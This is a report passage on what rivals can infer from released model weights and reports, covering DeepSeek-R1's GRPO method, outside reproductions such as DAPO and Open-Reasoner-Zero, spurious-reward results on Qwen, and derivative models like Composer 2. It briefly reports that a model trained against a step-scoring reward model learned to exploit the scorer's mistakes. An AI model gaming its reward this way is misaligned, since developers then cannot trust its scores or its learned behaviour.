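Memorised examples are hard to recognise without the original dataset, because a request copied from the training data looks much like a new one in the same style. Researchers have developed statistical tests of whether a given text was in a model's training data, usually based on how well the model predicts the text. Hayase and colleagues cite a survey in which many of these tests did little better than chance when the developer had removed duplicates from the data, as most developers now do.

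Rare tokens can reveal some of a model's training data. A model receives each token as a number, so it can't work out which characters an unfamiliar token contains. If it can translate a rare token, that token almost certainly appeared in its training data. Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss Leaks About OpenAI's Training Data*, used the gpt-oss weights to find tokens to test. The weights include a table with one row of numbers per token, and some Chinese phrases from gambling and adult websites had rows of unusually large magnitude. Finke asked several OpenAI models to translate 50 such tokens, four times each. Models from both the gpt-oss and the closed GPT-5 families recognised some of them.

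The models' recognition of certain tokens is good evidence that those strings were in the training data, but it doesn't show where they came from. The recognised tokens tended to have more search results on GitHub, a site for sharing code (ρ = 0.448). That fits with OpenAI having collected them there, but common strings would also appear more often elsewhere.

A rival gains little from knowing that some spam got past OpenAI's filters, and more from OpenAI's model card. According to the card, the training data consisted of trillions of tokens of text, with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge and a cutoff of June 2024. The card also states that OpenAI reused GPT-4o's filters for dangerous material such as biological weapons knowledge. But neither the card nor Finke's analysis would let anyone rebuild those filters.

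### Optimizers and other settings

Finke also found about 936 very short rows in the table, mostly for reserved tokens that training probably never used. Many developers apply weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at every step, and this could explain the short rows. If so, an outsider could in principle use their length to calculate how many steps the run took. If the learning rate is η and the strength of the decay is λ, each step multiplies an unused row by 1 − ηλ, so n steps multiply it by (1 − ηλ)ⁿ. An outsider can measure the final length, but needs the starting length, λ and η to work out n, and developers change η during a run. One reader objected that a row's length has several causes, and that the calculation assumes a particular kind of weight decay and a table that the model doesn't reuse for its output.

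Other researchers have tried to learn from examples how weights relate to training settings. They train a "model zoo", a large set of small networks with different settings, and then train a predictor on the weights. The networks in *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020) have only 4,970 weights each and differ in optimizer, learning rate, initialisation and several other settings. Simple statistics for each layer were enough to predict a network's accuracy without running it. *Hyper-Representations* (2021) extended the approach to predicting the training settings. According to *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (2026), such methods can also predict how many passes a network has made through its training data.

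These results show that settings leave traces in the weights. But a predictor needs many examples of similar networks with known settings, and nobody has those for frontier models. At 2.788 million GPU-hours per run, training 1,000 models like DeepSeek-V3 would take nearly 2.8 billion GPU-hours. A firm with that much compute would learn far more from its own runs than from inferring DeepSeek's settings.

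A zoo of small language models might be affordable, but the predictor would then have to work on much larger networks than it was trained on. Even the results for small networks are hard to compare because most research groups train their own zoos, as *A Model Zoo on Phase Transitions in Neural Networks* (2025) notes.

### Language models that read weights

In 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could often work out what a small network did from its weights alone, printed as text. In one test, they had Astra identify something close to what a rival would want to know. They gave it the middle layers of three small language models, one trained on Python code, one on romanised Japanese and one on English, and asked what language each had learned. Astra was right in all six attempts.

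In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated the study with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and newly trained networks. Claude answered "English" in all 15 attempts, so it was right every time about the English model. Anyone who had tested only that model would have concluded that Claude could read the language from the weights.

In the same 15 attempts, Claude was much better at finding attention heads that copy repeated text. It always included the head that Kundu had identified by running the full model, and every head it named had a higher measured copying score than every head it left out. In this case Claude did read the weights, by multiplying the relevant matrices and analysing the results.

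Kundu found a similar pattern with networks trained on simple control tasks. Claude tended to pick a well-known task with the same number of inputs and outputs. In one version of the test, Kundu added unused inputs to hide the task. Claude was right in all seven attempts where it noticed them and wrong in all 21 where it didn't.

In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 image classifiers of about 125,000 weights each and no tools to analyse them. Ahmed asked what each output meant in two of the three classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a widely used set of small photographs in ten classes, and Claude named all ten correctly for both. Ahmed also renumbered the outputs of a CIFAR-10 network, which doesn't change what it can recognise. Claude found real structure in the weights, because it still located the group of vehicle outputs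 in its new position. But it took the class names from memory, in CIFAR-10's usual order, and all nine pairs of classes that it interpreted were wrong.

Unfamiliar data caused worse mistakes. Claude mistook a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy for a classifier of animal photographs, and labelled the network's output for trees "frog". Ahmed ran most of these tests only once, and reading so many weights without a calculator may be too hard for any reader. But the errors were all biased towards famous datasets.

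Claude did recover one training setting when it worked out that a barely trained network had taken about three steps. The network contained running averages that start at 1 and, under the software's default settings, keep nine tenths of their old value at each step. If the new values are close to zero, the averages fall to 0.9, 0.81 and then 0.729, and Claude saw values near 0.729. The reasoning is sound, but the starting value's effect disappears within a few dozen steps, and large language models generally don't use this kind of running average.

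A correct guess is therefore good evidence of reading the weights only if the reader would have answered differently for different weights. Kundu and Ahmed checked this by including untrained or scrambled networks, renumbering outputs and using less familiar data. Astra's result on the three languages partly passes this test, since the same answer couldn't have been right for all three. But Takehi and colleagues made only two attempts per model, and Kundu notes that they stated no grading rules and reported no controls. Astra may also be better at this than Claude.

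Language models currently seem better at working out what a network computes than what its developer trained it on. This gives a rival limited help, because it can already study a released model's computations by running the model.

### What these methods don't recover

A rival can use a release to get rough proportions of the training data, fragments of its text and substitute fine-tuning data. The methods for getting these don't recover the filters, the order of the data or the failed runs. Filtering out a page has the same effect on the weights as never collecting it, so an outsider studying the finished model can at most notice that a kind of text seems rare. They can't tell whether the developer removed it or what rule the filter applied.

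The order of the training data affects the weights, but methods that estimate the quantities of data don't measure it. Merullo and colleagues found that their linear formulas appear after enough repetitions, regardless of when in training those repetitions occur, so a frequency estimate based on the formulas can't distinguish text used early in training from text used in mid-training. The order is valuable to know, since Moonshot's three image schedules led to different scores with the same share of images, and even a perfect estimate of the proportions would have been the same for all three.

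Unknown mid-training also causes problems for anyone who experiments on a released base model, as researchers found with Alibaba's Qwen. If a model improves quickly under a new method, the method may be good, or the developer may have already trained the model on similar problems.

Rivals can infer the least about failed training runs, because the developer doesn't release the weights from those runs. A rival who infers that 20% of a model's training data was code still doesn't know whether the developer tested 10% and 30% or just picked a number that seemed reasonable.

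## Rebuilding DeepSeek-R1's training method from its release

When a developer describes its training method, outsiders don't need to infer it from the weights. In January 2025, DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 with a report on how it trained the model, and within days other groups were trying to repeat the training. Their attempts are a good test of how much outsiders can learn from a release, because several teams worked from the same report and then published their own code, data and scores.

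### What DeepSeek published and what it withheld

DeepSeek released the weights of R1, an experimental model called R1-Zero, and six smaller models trained on R1's answers. Its report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes R1-Zero as the simplest of these. The team applied reinforcement learning to V3's base model without first training it on example answers. The model had to write out its reasoning and then a final answer. A program checked the answer by comparing it with a known one or by running code against test cases. It rewarded the model for a correct answer and, separately, for putting the reasoning between the right markers.

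Training with only these rewards raised the model's score from 15.6% to 71.0% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American high-school math competition. (A later version of the report gives the final score as 77.9%.) The model's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and more of them revisited earlier steps.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages. It fine-tuned the V3 base model on a few thousand readable worked solutions, then repeated the reinforcement learning with an extra reward for sticking to one language. Next it had the resulting model write many more solutions, kept about 600,000 correct ones, added 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing, and fine-tuned the base model again on the whole set. Finally, it ran a second round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless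 answers. Without access to the weights of OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek matched its score on AIME 2024 with 79.8%.

DeepSeek also described two approaches that failed. In one, a second model scored each reasoning step instead of just the final answer. The team found it hard to define a step or judge whether one was correct, and the model being trained learned to exploit the scorer's mistakes. The other was a tree search like the one in the Go program AlphaGo, which failed because text has far more possible continuations than a board game does. DeepSeek cautioned that its failures don't prove that either approach can't work.

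DeepSeek did not release its training data or training code. The January report gave the formula for the training algorithm but not the values of its main settings, such as the learning rate. The Swiss association CH Open (2025) published slides from a May 2025 talk on rebuilding R1, which list the missing pieces as training code, data, verifiers (the programs that check answers), and scaling and its trade-offs.

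### Group relative policy optimization

The algorithm itself was already public. DeepSeek had introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) in a 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning. The model writes a group of answers to each question and a program scores them. GRPO then converts each score into an advantage, which measures how much better or worse an answer did than the rest of its group:

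advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.433. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the correct answer more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely, in proportion to these advantages.

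If three of the four answers had been correct, each would have received 0.58 and the wrong one −1.73, so an unusual result always has the strongest effect. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

GRPO takes less compute than the older standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second model, typically as large as the first, to predict how well an answer will do. GRPO doesn't need the second model because it compares each answer with the group's average.

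Two further terms keep each update small. The first, clipping, limits how much a change in a text's probability can count. Let ρ be the new probability of a piece of text divided by its probability when the model wrote it, and let A be its advantage. GRPO maximises the smaller of ρ × A and the same product with ρ held between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, for example, making text with a positive advantage more than 20% more likely does not increase this value further. The second term is a penalty, with strength β, for drifting from a reference model, which is an earlier copy of the model being trained. The January report gave no values for ε or β.

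### TinyZero and Open R1

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TinyZero*, had a small version of R1's training method working by 24 January, within a week of the model's release. They trained Qwen2.5 models on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, such as making 25 from 3, 4 and 7 (3 × 7 + 4). Pan put the cost at $30, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI research team claims to reproduce DeepSeek core technologies for $30*, and said the 3-billion-parameter model learned to check its own attempts and search for better ones.

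TinyZero is good evidence that the core procedure works on a small model, but weak evidence that anyone could get R1's mathematical ability from the report. Countdown has only one kind of problem, and a program can generate and check as many examples of it as needed. Pan and colleagues applied DeepSeek's idea to base models from Alibaba without using DeepSeek's weights, and they trained the models with veRL, an open-source library from ByteDance.

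Hugging Face started a more ambitious project about a week after the release. Its launch post, *Open-R1*, credited DeepSeek with outlining the key steps of its recipe. The team set out to build "the missing pieces of the R1 pipeline" so that everyone could reproduce it, according to the project's repository, *Open R1*. They began with the smaller models trained on a stronger model's answers, which need no reinforcement learning, and published 220,000 worked mathematical solutions, according to Skila AI's *huggingface/open-r1*. The repository still describes the reproduction as a work in progress.

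### DAPO's twenty missing points

DeepSeek's report contained one result that outsiders could compare directly with their own. DeepSeek had applied R1-Zero's method to Qwen2.5-32B, a base model that anyone can download, and after more than 10,000 training steps the model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024. A team that started from the same weights and followed the report should have got about the same score.

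A collaboration led by ByteDance and Tsinghua University got 30% with plain GRPO (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, *DAPO*, 2025). The researchers noted that other groups were having similar trouble, and suspected that DeepSeek had left out critical details. In March 2025 they published a version with four changes, which reached 50% in half as many training steps as DeepSeek had used.

Yu and colleagues changed how training treats very long answers. Every training run has a length limit, and answers that reach it are usually penalized, even if their reasoning was sound up to that point. Yu and colleagues first excluded these cut-off answers from training. They then added a penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and increases linearly to −1 at 20,480.

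They raised the upper clipping limit, ε, from 0.2 to 0.28. At 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% can rise to at most 1.2%, while a token at 90% has a limit of 108%, which it can never reach. Training therefore strengthened what the model already tended to write and suppressed alternatives, until the answers in a group were nearly identical. The higher limit let unlikely tokens rise slightly more and kept the answers varied. They left the lower limit unchanged because loosening it would have allowed training to push unlikely tokens down to zero.

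They gave every token equal weight. Plain GRPO averages over each answer first and then over the group, so a token in a 10,000-token answer counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token answer. The model then learns too little from good long solutions and is barely penalized for long stretches of gibberish. The formula in DeepSeek's report treats each answer as a single unit, so it doesn't show how DeepSeek weighted the tokens.

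Finally, they dropped questions whose answers were all correct or all wrong, since every answer to such a question gets an advantage of zero. As a model improves, it gets every answer right on more questions, so the useful part of each batch shrinks. Their method keeps generating answers until the batch is full of questions with mixed results.

| Method (each row adds to the one above) | AIME 2024 |
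|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| Exclude cut-off answers | 36 |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38 |
| Penalise long answers gradually | 41 |
| Weight all tokens equally | 42 |
| Drop all-correct and all-wrong questions | 50 |

The last change may not be the most valuable, though it looks that way in the table, because each score depends on the changes already in place. A different order might have divided the twenty points differently. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the single point gained from equal token weights is less than a third of a problem. Yu and colleagues averaged over 32 attempts per problem, which removes most of the random variation in the model's answers but none of the variation between training runs. They kept equal weighting mainly because it made training more stable.

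They also had to build the data and verifiers that DeepSeek had withheld. A checking program can easily reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form, so they had a language model rewrite problems to have whole-number answers. If the original answer is 11 − 2√6, for example, the new version gives the form k − m√n and asks for k + m + n, which is 11 + 2 + 6 = 19. They published the resulting 17,000 problems along with their code.

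The paper also includes some of the practical knowledge that companies usually keep private. Yu and colleagues describe which curves they watched during a run, such as answer length and entropy (how varied the model's choices are), and how each one looks when training goes wrong. They warn that the reward on training problems is often a poor predictor of accuracy on new ones, and that small differences in data or settings can greatly change the result.

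### A simpler route, and DeepSeek's later disclosures

DAPO's four changes aren't the only way to make up the difference. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) used ordinary PPO, simple rule-based rewards and no penalty for drifting from a reference model. It reports that this method, starting from the same 32-billion-parameter base as DeepSeek's run, scored higher on AIME 2024 and two other tests in a tenth of the training steps. Teams define and size their steps differently, so this doesn't necessarily mean a tenth of the computing. The release includes the code, settings, data and weights.

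They stress one PPO setting, λ = 1. PPO estimates the effect of each token from later changes in predicted score, multiplying each change by λ once for every token in between. The common default of 0.95 does little harm in short answers. But over 100 tokens the multiplier falls to 0.95^100 ≈ 0.006, so the final result has almost no direct influence on the early steps of a long solution. With λ = 1, the final result has its full influence on every step.

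DeepSeek had found the same thing. A later, much longer version of *DeepSeek-R1* reports that, on a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when PPO's λ was 0.95 but nearly as well when it was 1. The outside team had therefore worked out a detail that DeepSeek knew but had left out of the January report.

The later version also includes the settings of the 47-point run, so it's possible to see how close ByteDance had come:

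| Setting | DeepSeek | DAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Answers per question | 16 | 16 |
| Answers per round of training | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| Updates per round | 16 | 16 |
| Learning rate | 0.000002 | 0.000001 |
| Longest answer, in tokens | 32,768 | 20,480 |
| Penalty for drifting (β) | 0.001 | none |

The first three rows match exactly. The values are powers of two, which are common choices in computing, so both teams may have followed the same habits. DeepSeek's higher length limit would have cut off fewer answers, which may partly explain why it did not need ByteDance's fix for truncated answers.

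The last row involves a more important omission. DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, or about 25 times over the run. With a fixed reference, the penalty would have kept pulling the model back towards the base model it started from. The formula in the January report includes the penalty but doesn't show that the reference changes. Both outside teams avoided the problem by removing the penalty, and Yu and colleagues explained that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it began.

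So DeepSeek did leave out details that affected the result, as Yu and colleagues suspected. But the outside teams worked around the omissions without finding out what DeepSeek had done. A rival usually needs a solution that works, even if it differs from the original.

DeepSeek also disclosed more about its data in the later version, although it still did not release the full set. It used 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles, and left out mathematical proofs because a program couldn't reliably check them. For more than 7,600 competition programming problems whose official tests were secret, DeepSeek had an earlier model write programs that generated test cases. It threw out any test that a correct solution failed, then kept those that caught incorrect solutions. Another lab could follow this description,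 but it would need its own problems and submissions.

### How Qwen's hidden training misled researchers

TinyZero, DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero all started from Qwen2.5, whose training data Alibaba had not published.

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues showed how misleading this could be. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with extra mathematical training, using random or incorrect rewards, and its accuracy still rose substantially (*Spurious Rewards Paradox*, 2026). Random rewards did not have this effect on Llama or OLMo models.

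A random reward contains no information about mathematics. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gives every answer a 50% chance of a reward of 1. In a group of four answers, a correct one is as likely to get an advantage of −1.73 as 1.73, and over many groups the effects should cancel out. The study also tests rewarding only wrong answers, and rewarding agreement with a wrong answer that the model tends to give. If scores rise under rewards like these, the model can't be learning mathematics from them, so the improvement has to come from something already in the weights.

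One possible explanation for the unreliable results is contamination. *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes them to test problems that had leaked into Qwen's training data. A model may have memorised an answer without producing it every time, so any training that makes it more consistent could raise its score. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* traces the change to particular layers, which it describes as switching the model from reasoning to recall. However, that study counts a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This partly assumes the conclusion, because a model could also start getting a problem right for other reasons.

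Another explanation is that clipping turns random rewards into a slight preference for whatever the model usually writes. In the DAPO example, one token has a probability of 1% and another has 90%. If a few random updates lift the rare token above its limit of 1.2%, further positive advantages no longer raise it, but negative ones still lower it. The common token has no effective upper limit, so this doesn't happen to it. (The lower limit has a similar effect in reverse, but it applies to both tokens.) A model can therefore improve without learning anything new if its usual approach to a problem is better than its occasional ones.

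*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) supports a version of this view. It argues that clipped training under random rewards mainly changes the model's entropy, and it doesn't treat this as a substitute for real rewards, since a model can also become more consistent in a poor approach. It also argues that contamination doesn't explain its results, because none of its training datasets appear among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. This is reasonable evidence, but it assumes Alibaba's list is complete, and a list of sources doesn't rule out copies of the same problems on ordinary web pages.

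A developer can't easily rule that out, even with full access to the data. DeepSeek removed about six million texts from its mathematical pretraining data because they shared ten-word sequences with test questions or solutions, but it acknowledges that paraphrased problems could still have got through. A better check is to use problems written after the model was trained. R1 solved 75% of the problems on the 2025 AIME and 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, so memory of the older problems can account for at most a small part of its 2024 score.

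The reasoning habits a model has before reinforcement learning may also help explain how much it improves. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, studied Qwen and Llama models and identified four habits that predict improvement: checking results, abandoning an approach that isn't working, setting intermediate goals and working backwards from the goal. In the Countdown example, working backwards means noticing that 25 − 4 = 21 and that 21 is 3 × 7. Models that lacked these habits improved much more under reinforcement learning after a small amount of fine-tuning on text that contained them. Because the researchers added the habits themselves, this is better evidence that the habits cause improvement than a comparison of finished models would be.

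Yu and colleagues seem to disagree. They report that checking and backtracking were virtually absent early in their Qwen run and emerged during training. The two findings may be compatible, because a habit that shows up in one answer out of a thousand looks absent to someone reading samples, yet reinforcement learning can still strengthen it. DeepSeek's later figures for R1-Zero would fit this explanation. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent during training, so at least some of them were there at the start, though the list also includes "but" and "however", which any text contains. "Wait" was nearly absent until about step 4,000 and became common only after step 8,000.

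If such habits come from earlier training, a developer should be able to add them on purpose. *OctoThinker* (2025) tried this with Llama by continuing text prediction in two stages. The first stage used mathematical data and a constant learning rate. The second lowered the learning rate and split the model into several branches, each trained on different data. Lowering the rate increases the effect of the new data, so the second stage can be short, and the first needs to be run only once for all the branches. The paper concludes that this mid-training makes a model respond better to reinforcement learning, which suggests that Llama's poor response was at least partly due to its training data rather than its design.

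Many readers similarly mistook R1's chatty, first-person reasoning ("I need to check this") for a product of reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek later explained that it had chosen this style for users' benefit. Human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's solutions in a conversational tone, a language model rewrote many more to match, and annotators checked the results before DeepSeek trained R1 on them. R1-Zero, which was trained without such examples, usually wrote "we" or avoided pronouns.

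Researchers haven't settled how much of the Qwen effect comes from memorised tests, from clipping or from useful habits, and the balance may differ between benchmarks. All three depend on what Alibaba put into the model, so a rival lab that tests a new training method on Qwen may see a large improvement, then get none when it applies the method to its own base model. The lab can reduce this risk by including a random reward as a control and by repeating the experiment on other models, as *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) did with a range of open base models. With fully open models such as OLMo, anyone can also search the training data for the test problems.

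The same doubt applies to DAPO's 50%, but less strongly to its comparisons with other runs. The AIME 2024 problems were online months before Alibaba released Qwen2.5, so the model may have seen some of them. But DeepSeek's run and ByteDance's 30% run started from the same weights and would have had the same advantage. The twenty-point improvement is therefore probably real for this base model. Yu and colleagues didn't test whether it carries over to a different one.

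### Where the rebuilders' knowledge came from

Until R1, the recipe behind OpenAI's reasoning models was, as Hugging Face put it, a well-kept secret, and labs were trying several complicated approaches. The DeepSeek-R1 paper showed rivals that a year-old algorithm and an automatic answer check were enough to train a reasoning model if the base model was good. A lab could then reconsider its plans to pay people to label individual reasoning steps, or skip that experiment if it had not yet started.

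The paper also gave them a score to aim for. ByteDance's researchers knew that something was wrong with their first run because DeepSeek had got 47% from the same base model. Without that figure, they might have accepted 30% as what the method could do. This is a surprisingly large benefit from one number in a table, and DeepSeek included it for another purpose, to compare reinforcement learning with training on R1's answers. (Training on R1's answers won easily, with 72.6%.)

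R1's weights contributed much less to the rebuilding of its method. TinyZero, DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero all trained other models, and the 47-point model is not among the eight that DeepSeek released. The R1 weights were useful for generating worked solutions, and they let outsiders confirm DeepSeek's reported scores, using instructions in Hugging Face's repository. As with compressed attention, proof that the method works makes it easier for a firm to commit to it. But Alibaba's weights were more useful than DeepSeek's for learning the method, because they gave everyone a common starting point for experiments at a manageable size.

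ByteDance's DAPO team had to work out for itself how to gain the twenty missing points, and it also had to collect the problems and build the verifiers. The team was unusually well prepared, with a mature training library and five members who had just written a paper on why PPO collapses when answers are long. Even so, it took about two months to match a result on one benchmark, and its 32-billion-parameter model remained far below R1. A less experienced team with only DeepSeek's January report would presumably have needed longer, although after March it could download ByteDance's code instead.

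None of these projects meets the standard for successors, because they all further trained Alibaba's models. But a firm can apply the method to its own next model. Reinforcement learning of this kind also takes much less compute than pretraining. DeepSeek says training R1-Zero and R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours in total, about 5.5% of what V3's pretraining took. That excludes trial runs on a 30-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek used to gain confidence before scaling up. A rival that already has a strong base model can run such experiments, find its mistakes and start again a few times, which it can't do with a full pretraining run.

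Later developers could also build on work published after DeepSeek's report. *Ring-Zero* (July 2026) describes R1-Zero-style training of a trillion-parameter model. It cites DAPO, SimpleRL-Zoo, and an open-source framework for reinforcement learning, as well as other researchers' warning about a hidden fault in efficient training software. By then, other teams had spent eighteen months finding problems that the original release didn't mention, and had published many of the solutions.

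## Continuing training from released weights

The teams that rebuilt R1's method all started from models that Alibaba had already pretrained. Some companies also make commercial models by continuing to train another developer's weights. Nvidia, the start-up Prime Intellect and the coding company Cursor have each made a derivative this way that beat the original on several tests. Although a derivative isn't a successor, making one saves a lot of computing, and the firm may learn skills that it later needs for a model of its own.

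### Six ways to change a released model

| Method | What the derivative inherits | What its developer can change |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example answers | design, tokenizer, most knowledge | style, format, ways of working through a problem |
| Reinforcement learning | design, tokenizer, most knowledge | success at tasks that a program or another model can score |
| Continued pretraining | design, tokenizer, much of the earlier knowledge | knowledge of chosen subjects, length of text it can handle |
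| Pruning and retraining | tokenizer, most of the remaining weights | size, speed and memory use |
| Adding layers | tokenizer, the existing layers | depth |
| Copying a dense model's layers into experts | tokenizer, attention, a starting point for every expert | total size, with a smaller increase in computing per token |

Cursor built Composer 2, a coding model from March 2026, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor first continued pretraining Kimi K2.5 on text that was mostly code. It used sequences of 32,000 tokens for most of this training, then 256,000 for a shorter stage. It then fine-tuned the model briefly and ran reinforcement learning in simulated sessions of its own coding tool.

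Cursor's researchers also tested whether the extra pretraining helps the reinforcement learning that follows. They made three versions of a smaller Qwen model, with small, medium and large amounts of extra pretraining, then put all three through the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The better a version had become at predicting code, the higher the rewards it received. The evidence is thin, since it comes from only three versions of one model.

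Nvidia pruned Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to make the 253-billion-parameter Llama-Nemotron Ultra, using a method it calls Puzzle. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) describes how Nvidia trained several more efficient replacements for each layer to imitate that layer's output. Some had no attention, and others had a feed-forward network as narrow as 10% of the original width. Ten versions of each of Llama's 126 layers would give 10^126 possible models, too many to try. Puzzle therefore scores each replacement separately, and a solver picks the best combination within set limits on memory and speed.

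A layer's score doesn't fully reflect the effect of changing its neighbours too, so Nvidia retrained the assembled model. It spent 65 billion tokens training it to match the original model's predictions, then continued pretraining on 88 billion tokens of its own data. Where Puzzle had removed attention from several layers in a row, Nvidia also merged the remaining feed-forward networks into fewer, wider ones that run in parallel. The final model responded 1.71 times as fast as the original.

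A developer can also make a model deeper. For example, it could join the first 24 layers of a 32-layer model to the last 24 layers of a second copy, producing a 48-layer model in which layers 9 to 24 appear twice. At the joint, layer 9 receives the output of layer 24, although it was trained on the output of layer 8. The enlarged model therefore needs more training to repair the joint before the extra depth can help. Cursor's additions to K2.5 were less disruptive. It trained new layers that predict several tokens ahead. The main model can check a batch of these predictions at once instead of generating every token separately, which makes it faster but no more capable.

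Copying a dense model's layers into experts, which engineers call upcycling, avoids the initial damage. The developer replaces each feed-forward network F with, say, eight identical copies and adds a router that picks two per token. If the router gives the two copies weights w₁ and w₂ that add up to 1, the output for a token x doesn't change:

w₁F(x) + w₂F(x) = F(x)

Suppose the dense model has 8 billion parameters, 6 billion of them in feed-forward networks. With eight experts, the new model has 8 × 6 + 2 = 50 billion parameters. Each token goes through two experts, so it uses 2 × 6 + 2 = 14 billion. At first the extra experts add nothing, because all eight are the same. They become different only as the router sends them different tokens, so the benefit depends on how long the developer keeps training.

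### How much computing the base saves

Developers commonly estimate the computing for a training run with a simple formula:

compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

When the model reads a token, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six. This count leaves out the comparisons between tokens in attention. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters, so the estimate is 6 × 37 billion = 222 billion operations per token, a little below the 250 billion that DeepSeek's engineers estimated.

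For Kimi K2, with about 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens, the formula gives:

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (15.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations

Pretraining K2 on another trillion tokens would take 1.9 × 10²³ operations, about 6% of what Moonshot used for its original pretraining run. A firm that starts from the released weights and adds a trillion tokens of its own choosing therefore needs about 94% less computing than if it had to repeat Moonshot's run first.

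Prime Intellect used even less compute for fine-tuning. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes a model the company trained from the base version of Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters and uses 12 billion per token. The datasets for the main fine-tuning stage total about 217 billion tokens, so one pass takes 1.6 × 10²² operations, around half a percent of the compute for K2's pretraining. Nvidia's retraining of the pruned Llama used fewer tokens but took about 2.3 × 10²³ operations, because the model is dense and uses all 253 billion parameters for every token.

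Cursor's numbers are very different. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the base, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). If the base took 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations, Cursor used about 9 × 10²⁴ more. The Decoder reported that Cursor put its own share at 85% for Composer 2.5, released in May, or 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly six times K2's pretraining. Both figures are probably too low, since Moonshot trained K2.5 further after K2. They also depend on Cursor counting compute the same way as the formula.

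Cursor could apparently have paid for a pretraining run of K2's size, since it spent several times as much on the training that followed. But the formula covers only the final run. Cursor would also have needed trillions of tokens of suitable text, ablations to choose a design and data mixture, and an allowance for failed runs. A release spares a firm that work, which is probably worth more than the saved computing to a company that spends heavily on reinforcement learning.

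### Results against the original

All three developers name the starting model in their technical reports, but Cursor did not mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2. After users worked out where the model came from, Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission a mistake. Moonshot then confirmed the model's origin in a statement that Willison reproduces, and said Cursor used K2.5 through a commercial partnership with the hosting company Fireworks AI.

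The table compares derivatives with the models they came from. The Llama-Nemotron scores are from before Nvidia's final fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

| Derivative and original | Test | Original | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra, from Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | MMLU (general knowledge) | 88.6 | 88.1 |
| | MATH500 (mathematics) | 69.6 | 80.4 |
| | RULER (texts of 128,000 tokens) | 73.7 | 83.2 |
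| INTELLECT-3, compared with Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 82.0 | 88.0 |
| | LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 61.5 | 69.3 |
| | GPQA (science) | 73.3 | 74.4 |
| | MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 73.9 | 81.9 |
| Composer 2, from Kimi K2.5 | CursorBench (coding in Cursor) | 36.0 | 61.3 |
| | SWE-bench Multilingual (fixing bugs) | 65.1 | 73.7 |
| | Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 47.3 | 61.7 |

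INTELLECT-3 gives the clearest comparison, because Prime Intellect and Zhipu each post-trained the same base model. Any difference between the resulting models must come from post-training, and Prime Intellect's did better on every test it ran. But Prime Intellect had the advantages of finishing months later, with more published methods to draw on, and of fine-tuning on worked solutions from a later version of DeepSeek-R1. The project used little compute compared with pretraining, but a lot compared with DeepSeek's post-training. Prime Intellect ran 512 GPUs over two months, including ablations, which comes to at most about 740,000 GPU-hours, or five times what DeepSeek reported for R1-Zero and R1 together.

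Scores were still rising when Prime Intellect stopped training, so the base model may not have reached its limit. But Zhipu's next model, GLM-4.6, which is more than three times as large as INTELLECT-3, beat it on five of the six tests that Senghaas and colleagues report.

Composer 2's 25-point lead on CursorBench is less impressive than it looks because the tasks come from the work of Cursor's own engineers, and Cursor trained Composer with the same tools the test uses. On the public SWE-bench Multilingual, K2.5 scored 65.1 when Cursor tested it but 73.0 when Moonshot did, which nearly matches Composer 2's score. The improvement on Terminal-Bench is more convincing, since even Moonshot's own figure for K2.5, 50.8, is 11 points below Composer 2's. Some outside evidence also supports the newer Composer 2.5, which ranks third on the Coding Agent Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis,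 according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

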